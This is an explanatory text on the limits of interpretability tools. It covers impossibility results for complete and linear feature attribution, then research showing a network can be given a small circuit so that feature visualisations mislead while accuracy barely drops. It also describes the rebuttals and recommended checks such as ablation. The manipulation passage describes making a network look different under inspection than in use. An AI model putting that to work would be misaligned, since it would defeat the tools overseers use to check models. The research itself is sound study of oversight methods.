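*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what complete and linear attribution methods can reveal. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

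A small example shows the problem. Suppose an output y depends on one activation, a = 2, and the baseline is zero:

| Function | y at a = 0 | y at a = 2 | Attribution to a | Effect of raising a slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(1, a) | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| y = a/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | y rises |
| y = min(2a, 3 − a) | 0 | 1 | 1 | y falls |

Completeness forces all three attributions to be 1, so nobody can tell from the attribution what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks of moderate size, any attribution can go with any behaviour near the input. A test based only on the attribution then satisfies

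specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the worst-case model. A test with 90% sensitivity has at most 10% specificity, so it is no better than guessing.

Trained networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting the effect of changing one pixel. So did plain gradients and two other local methods that the theorem doesn't cover. This is a particularly hard test because a single pixel usually matters little in a photograph.

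The theorem is about inputs, but its argument also works for neurons if we treat one layer's activations as the inputs to the layers above. The theorem therefore applies to complete and linear neuron scores, such as Shapley values for the class score. It doesn't apply to the last layer of a network with average pooling, where the contributions are exact.

In all three rows of the table, setting a to 0 lowers y by 1, which matches the attribution. Complete scores can predict the effect of setting a single neuron to 0, but not always when several neurons interact.

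Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model and then querying it repeatedly. For a neuron, this means setting its activation to several values and recording the model's output each time. Ablation is the simplest version of this test, so it makes sense to use attributions to choose neurons and ablation to check them.

Attributing a decision to groups of neurons may also help when two neurons can replace each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but it also gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

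### Feature visualisations that can be manipulated

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthetic images of neurons are misleading. One method adds a small circuit. Let F be a neuron that detects feathers, D one that detects doughnuts, and E a classifier that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a very large constant k, the new neuron can compute

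A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE).

On a photograph, E is 1, which suppresses the second term, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, which suppresses the first term, so the method produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed the visualisations for a whole layer of Inception-V1 this way, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

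Few people would manipulate their own network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested a normal one. They compared how photographs of a class and a synthetic image for the same class activated Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated classes. The network evidently processes the synthetic images differently, so they are a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

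Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied in *Prototype Generation* with synthetic images that produce more natural activations. In a ResNet-18, the activations for these images had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the mean activations for their class, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs. But they adjusted part of the method to improve this kind of similarity, and they made images only for output classes, so their results don't show that visualisations of hidden neurons are equally natural.

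Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images activate a neuron most and least can't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to a new image, unless one already knows a great deal about the neuron. Tagade and Rumbelow reply that no finite test set can guarantee a model's behaviour on new images either, and they recommend using visualisations alongside other measures.

These objections concern what a neuron detects. Researchers can still measure the neuron's contribution to the decision on a real photograph by ablating it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining it with images from a dataset. But other researchers have shown how to manipulate a neuron's top dataset images as well.
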